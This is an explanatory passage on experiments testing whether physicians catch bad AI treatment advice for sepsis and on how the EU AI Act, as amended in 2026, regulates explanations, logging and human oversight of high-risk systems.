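Physicians who saw a single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid, although the researchers had thought that less prescriptive advice might make physicians reason more for themselves. None of the three types of advice produced significantly better or worse decisions than no advice.

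The gap between 56.3% and 31.8% shows that physicians did not simply obey poor advice. Physicians without any advice also did much better than 31.8%, at 47.1%, so the gap is not evidence that the advice helped. The fairer comparison is between 56.3% and 47.1%, and that difference could be due to chance.

Physicians who saw a recommendation chose exactly that treatment 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for those who had no advice. The increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor, which suggests some automation bias. But many physicians who got poor advice chose a neighbouring treatment, for instance by accepting the fluid and changing the vasopressor. These were much more likely to be optimal than treatments further from the advice.

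In one case, a woman had sepsis from a kidney infection and very low blood pressure. When physicians saw a program's recommendation for her, the share who chose to add a vasopressor only if fluids failed rose by 24 percentage points. The program could not have recommended this plan, because its list of treatments included no conditional ones.

Sivaraman and colleagues think that physicians reassessed the patient because the advice conflicted with their own plans. One participant felt that "someone else was watching over me judging my decision". If they are right, even mediocre advice can be useful because it prompts physicians to think again, whether or not they understand how the program works. Still, 23 of the 158 participants who left comments asked for a causal explanation of the advice.

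### Explanations in other medical tasks

Nagendran and colleagues report an experiment by Susanne Gaube and colleagues in which physicians who did not specialise in reading X-rays made more accurate diagnoses from chest X-rays when the advice they received came with an explanation. The explanation was a mark on the image. All of the advice was correct, so the experiment showed that an explanation can help people use good advice, but it did not test whether an explanation helps them reject bad advice.

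Experiments with bad advice have been less encouraging. When Maia Jacobs and colleagues had clinicians choose antidepressants, explanations did not protect them from deliberately poor recommendations.

In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose hospital patients who had suddenly developed breathing problems. The clinicians' accuracy was 73% without AI. It rose by 2.9 percentage points with a good model, and by 4.4 points if the model also showed heat maps of the X-rays. They also diagnosed some patients with a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. That model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

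The experiments by Jacobs and Jabbour are more informative about oversight than the sepsis studies, because they included bad advice both with and without explanations. They suggest that common types of explanation do little to help clinicians catch errors, but this may not hold for every task. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, the earlier paper by Sivaraman and colleagues, describes the effects of explanations as mixed and inconsistent across studies. The Jacobs and Jabbour results are also not evidence against Rudin's proposal to use models that people can follow, since the explanations came from separate methods.

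### Simulated patients and real ones

None of the sepsis experiments could measure whether patients survived. Sivaraman and colleagues relied on specialists' ratings of treatments instead, and the specialists disagreed enough about 28 of the 88 treatments to need a discussion. A real patient might have done better on a treatment that the specialists rated lower.

The mock ward also differed from a hospital. The physicians made one decision per patient, with no time pressure, and could not see how the patient responded. Doctors normally set a target for blood pressure and let a nurse adjust the dose, so the physicians were not used to choosing an exact hourly dose. Doctors in a hospital have other patients, and they may check advice less carefully when no researcher is in the room. But they can also re-examine the patient an hour later and correct a mistake.

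A system can do well in tests and still make care worse in practice. Festor and colleagues cite an alert system for sudden kidney injury that performed well on past records but worsened outcomes when hospitals used it.

Simulations are also poorly suited to testing software that is better than doctors. Festor and colleagues designed the unsafe doses so that most clinicians would consider them inappropriate. That makes sense for extreme doses, but advice can also look inappropriate because current practice is wrong. The AI Clinician recommended vasopressors nearly twice as often as doctors gave them, and a doctor at the bedside cannot tell whether that is a mistake or an improvement on current practice. A doctor who stops every unusual dose will prevent some deaths but may cause others by blocking better treatment.

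Nagendran and colleagues point out that software may be valuable because it finds patterns that doctors have missed, but doctors may find an explanation based on such a pattern implausible. A clinical trial that compared patients' survival would be better evidence than any explanation.

### What a doctor's review is worth in law

Some laws treat a professional's review as a safeguard. The US exemption, for example, covers software whose basis a doctor can independently review. In the mock-ward experiment, physicians stopped most of the extreme doses, which gives this approach some support. But they still let 17% of the unsafe doses through, or 8% if every request for help would have led to a correction, even with plenty of time and four explanations on the screen. A doctor with several patients in danger would probably miss more. This supports the FDA's view that doctors cannot be expected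 to review urgent advice properly.

The experiments give less support to the idea that showing doctors the basis for a recommendation makes their review of it effective. A law can reasonably require explanations so that doctors can question the advice or investigators can reconstruct an error. But it should not treat an explanation, or doctors' approval of it, as proof that doctors will catch wrong doses.

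A regulator could ask for direct evidence instead. The company would show doctors right and wrong recommendations, some with explanations and some without, and count how many of each the doctors rejected. If the explanations work, they should lead doctors to reject more wrong recommendations without rejecting more right ones. The wrong recommendations should include subtle errors as well as absurd ones.

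Such a test would have to be larger than the experiments so far. Suppose explanations raised the share of wrong doses that doctors stop from 83% to 92%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, researchers would need about 420 wrong recommendations, half of them with explanations. Festor and colleagues had 76. If each physician saw two wrong recommendations, the test would take about 210 physicians. That would be a serious expense for a small company, and a major update to the software might require another test.

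Hospitals can make review safer without waiting for better explanations. In the mock ward, the option of asking a senior colleague improved results by up to nine percentage points. A rule that junior doctors may use dosing software only when a senior doctor is available would address a weakness the experiment found.

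## Which of these decisions the EU AI Act requires to be explained

The EU AI Act requires explanations and human review for software it classifies as high-risk, despite the doubts the sepsis experiments raise. The European Parliament and the member states adopted the Act in 2024, and in July 2026 they postponed most of these requirements.

The Act covers only AI systems, which it defines as systems that infer from their input how to generate an output. Hand-coded dosing rules and MCAS probably don't meet this definition. The Act therefore leaves out some of the software that is easiest to understand.

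### Two routes to high-risk status

A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to. Under Article 6(1), it must meet two conditions:

1. The system is a product under one of the safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product.
2. That law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) define a safety component as one that serves to prevent harm or whose failure would endanger people or property. Lane assistance counts, for example, even if a carmaker sells it as a comfort feature, because a fault could steer the car into a collision.

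The high-risk duties apply directly to products listed in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. Only a few articles of the Act apply to products in Section B, such as cars and trains. Those articles mainly require the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules for these products. A carmaker therefore does not have to follow the Act's article on logging unless a future car regulation repeats it.

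A system can also be high-risk because of its use. *Annex III* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. A developer can avoid the classification by showing that the system does only minor work, such as a narrow procedural task, unless the system profiles people.

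Adding a human reviewer is not enough to avoid it, because the European Commission considers that a reviewer does not change what the system is for. This is a sensible difference from the US exemption for decision support, which software can qualify for even if no doctor carries out the review it enables.

### Who owes what to whom

The Act gives most duties to the provider, which develops the system and markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it professionally. For a hospital's dosing program, the provider is the software company and the deployer is the hospital.

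| Article | Who must act | For whom | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Deployer and authorities | Build in automatic logs |
| 13 | Provider | Deployer | Make the output interpretable and supply instructions |
| 14 | Provider, then deployer | People the system could harm | Make human oversight effective |
| 86 | Deployer | Person affected by a decision | Explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

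Article 12 requires logs of events that help people identify risks and monitor the system. It does not require every log to contain inputs or internal states, such as the labels investigators used in Tempe.

The article is more specific about police face searches. The log must show when each search took place, which database the software searched, which image led to a match, and who verified the result. It doesn't have to include the scores or the other candidates. If Osorio had been arrested in the EU under these rules, the log might not have shown that the software also returned a second person.

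Deployers must keep logs for at least six months, but Osorio sued about a year after his arrest, when logs kept only for that minimum could already have been deleted. Article 26 partly makes up for this by requiring police to document each search in the case file. A detective could still write "investigatory tools" in a warrant application, but the file would show which tool he had used.

Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, override them and stop them. These people must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness is weak protection, since students in a study by Lyell and colleagues relied on faulty alerts despite a warning.

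For face searches, Article 14 also requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt the police if they consider this disproportionate. The safeguard is weaker than it sounds because both people may make the same mistake, as with Uber's three reviewers.

A rule in Article 26 would have helped Osorio more, because it bars police from relying on a match alone for a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone. The European Commission suggests that officers check, for example, whether the person was somewhere else at the time, as Osorio was.

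### Does Article 13 require interpretable models?

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires a design "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the circumstances that could reduce it. When appropriate, the instructions must cover how well the system works for particular groups.

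One can read the article as requiring interpretable models. It concerns how developers design the system and treats the instructions as a separate duty, so the duty to design a transparent system would add nothing if a good manual were enough. Article 14 also refers to interpreting the output "correctly", and a doctor who relies on a low-fidelity explanation of a neural network may not be doing that.

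The wording better supports the view that an opaque model can comply if the deployer gets adequate information. Deployers must be able to interpret the output, which is different from following the calculation, and the degree of transparency need only be "appropriate". The instructions must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", which implies that some lawful systems have no such ability. The Act also contains detailed rules for remote face searches, which run on neural networks that nobody can follow. Legislators are unlikely to have written those rules if Article 13 banned the networks.

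But instructions alone should not satisfy the design duty. If a dosing network displays only "4 mg", the doctor cannot tell whether it accounted for the patient's fluconazole, however good the manual is. The developer would at least have to make the network show which medicines it took into account. Similarly, a detective needs to know that a match score is not a probability of guilt.

Article 13 therefore seems to require whatever the deployer needs to use the output properly. For some tasks, an interpretable model may be the easiest way to provide that. The article sets no minimum fidelity for explanations of individual outputs and, unlike EASA's draft objectives for pilots, does not specify when an explanation must be given.

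### Which of the six systems Article 86 reaches

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision about them based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right does not cover critical infrastructure systems, and EU or national law can add other exceptions.

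The table applies the amended Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), to six kinds of system.

| System | Route to high-risk status | Articles 12 to 14 | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | Annex I, Section B | Not directly | No |
| Aircraft landing aid | Annex I, Section B, at least for drones | Not directly | No |
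| Police face search | Annex III, biometrics | Yes, from 2 December 2027 | Yes, with exceptions |
| Courier's selfie check | Possibly Annex III, employment | Only if the employment category covers it | Only if the employment category covers it and no other EU law gives the right |
| Hospital dosing program | Annex I, Section A, if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment | If so, from 2 August 2028 | No |
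| Automatic insulin pump | Annex I, Section A, on the same condition | If so, from 2 August 2028 | No |

**Cars and aircraft.** Under the Commission's draft guidelines, the road traffic systems in Annex III are those that road authorities and similar operators use, such as software that adjusts traffic lights, and not self-driving cars. Article 86 excludes critical infrastructure, so even someone injured because such software turned two conflicting lights green could not use it to demand an explanation.

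The aviation safety entry in Annex I refers to uncrewed aircraft, so it may not cover a landing aid in an airliner. This makes little practical difference, because rules for AI in both kinds of aircraft have to come mainly through aviation law.

**Police face searches.** Article 86 adds the most for police face searches, because the GDPR's right to an explanation does not cover police investigations. Suppose police in an EU country arrest a man after software matches his old booking photo to a bank camera image. They would have to tell him that the software had suggested him as a match, and give the main elements of their decision to arrest him. If they had no other evidence, he would learn that from the explanation. They would not have to explain how the software compared the faces.

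He might still not get an explanation. National law may restrict the right, for instance to protect an investigation. The article also covers only decisions "taken by the deployer", which here is the police, and in many cases a judge decides whether to issue an arrest warrant. The Court of Justice closed a similar gap in the GDPR when it treated SCHUFA's credit score as a decision, but it would have to extend that reasoning to the AI Act.

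Police can run the search without a judge's permission to identify a suspect if they have objective facts linking that person to the crime. They need authorisation to track a suspect with such software afterwards, and must request it within 48 hours of starting.

**Selfie checks.** The biometric category excludes software whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. The European Commission's *Biometrics* gives the example of logging in to a bank account. Excluded software can still be high-risk under another category, such as employment, which covers software for decisions that affect the terms of someone's work or end it.

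Under the draft guidelines, permanently suspending a platform account is equivalent to dismissal, and long or frequent suspensions may have similar effects. They also treat components that jointly influence a decision as a single system, so a company could not avoid the category by separating the face check from the software that closes accounts.

A delivery company could reply that the check confirms identity and does not evaluate work. The guidelines exclude monitoring that serves only safety or the protection of company assets. The classification also depends on the purpose the provider states, and the developer of a general face check may never have intended it for dismissing couriers. But a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties under Article 25.

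A check that only asks the courier for another photo probably falls outside the employment category, but one that automatically closes accounts after two failures is harder to exclude. The Commission's examples of high-risk systems include software that suspends online tutors whose scores stay low, although that software, unlike an identity check, evaluates their work.

Even if the courier's check is high-risk, Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, reads this as giving priority to the GDPR. If software alone locked the courier out, he would rely on the GDPR. Article 86 could help if an employee made the final decision, because it does not require the decision to be fully automated.

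Platform couriers should also get an explanation under the EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026. The directive covers decisions that automated systems make or support. Article 86 could therefore matter more to a warehouse employee, who does not work through a platform.

**Dosing programs and insulin pumps.** Annex III covers software that public authorities use to decide eligibility for health care and software that prioritises emergency patients, but not software that chooses a dose. A patient who received 13.6 mg instead of 4 mg would therefore have no right to an explanation under Article 86. The hospital's duty to tell people that it uses a high-risk system also applies only to systems listed in Annex III.

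Injured patients have other remedies, which is one argument for this gap. Under the new product liability rules, a court can order the maker to disclose its evidence, but patients can only ask for it if they suspect that software was involved. A duty to tell patients when software was involved would be a small burden on the hospital.

A patient who wears a pump at home is probably not a deployer under the Act, because the definition excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. The instructions required by Article 13 are for deployers, so the patient would have to rely on the instructions that medical device law requires.

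### What the 2026 amendment changed

The amendment, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for Annex III systems were due to begin. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The duties for products under Annex I start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

It is unclear whether Article 86 already applies. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the delay covers only Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Read literally, the Act has granted the right since 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules defining them are in the postponed chapter. A company could answer a request for an explanation by arguing that no system is legally high-risk yet.

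Machinery has moved to Section B, but medical devices remain in Section A, so their makers still face the high-risk duties directly. However, a new paragraph in Article 2 allows the Commission to limit several duties, including those in Articles 12 to 14, where product safety law already protects people at least as well. The Commission must specify these limits by 2 August 2027. The maker of an insulin pump may therefore never have to apply the logging article in full.

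The Commission's guidelines on classification are also unfinished. According to Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, the Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The guidelines do not bind courts, so a judge could decide that selfie checks fall outside the employment category whatever the final text says.

### Whether the delay was justified

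The main argument for the delay is that companies did not yet know how to comply. The law firm Freshfields says the technical standards companies need to show that they comply would not be ready by August 2026. CMS, another law firm, says that guidance was also late and that member states were slow to set up their supervisory authorities.

The lack of a standard is a serious problem for a duty as vague as "sufficiently transparent". The developer of a dosing network would have to guess whether showing the patient's medicines is enough, and two national authorities might give different answers. The Act also set a deadline of 2 February 2026 for the classification guidelines, but companies got only a draft, less than three months before the duties were due to start.

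One argument against the delay is that several of the duties are clear enough to follow without a technical standard. For example, a police force can record who verified a match, and an employer can tell a worker what part software played in a dismissal. The delay also means that the Act's ban on decisions based on a match alone will not protect people whom software wrongly identifies before December 2027, although other laws may.

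The delay may also have effects after 2027, because a later start exempts more systems. Outside the public sector, Article 111 generally exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, until their design changes significantly.

The AI Act will not require any dosing program to keep a log before August 2028. Until then, a patient claiming compensation can benefit from the product liability directive's presumption about missing logs only if another law requires a log.

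Legislators could have postponed the duties that depend on standards and kept the simpler ones, such as recording who verified a face match. Companies that run selfie checks could fairly object that they first need to know whether their systems are high-risk. That objection doesn't apply to police face searches, which Annex III clearly covers.
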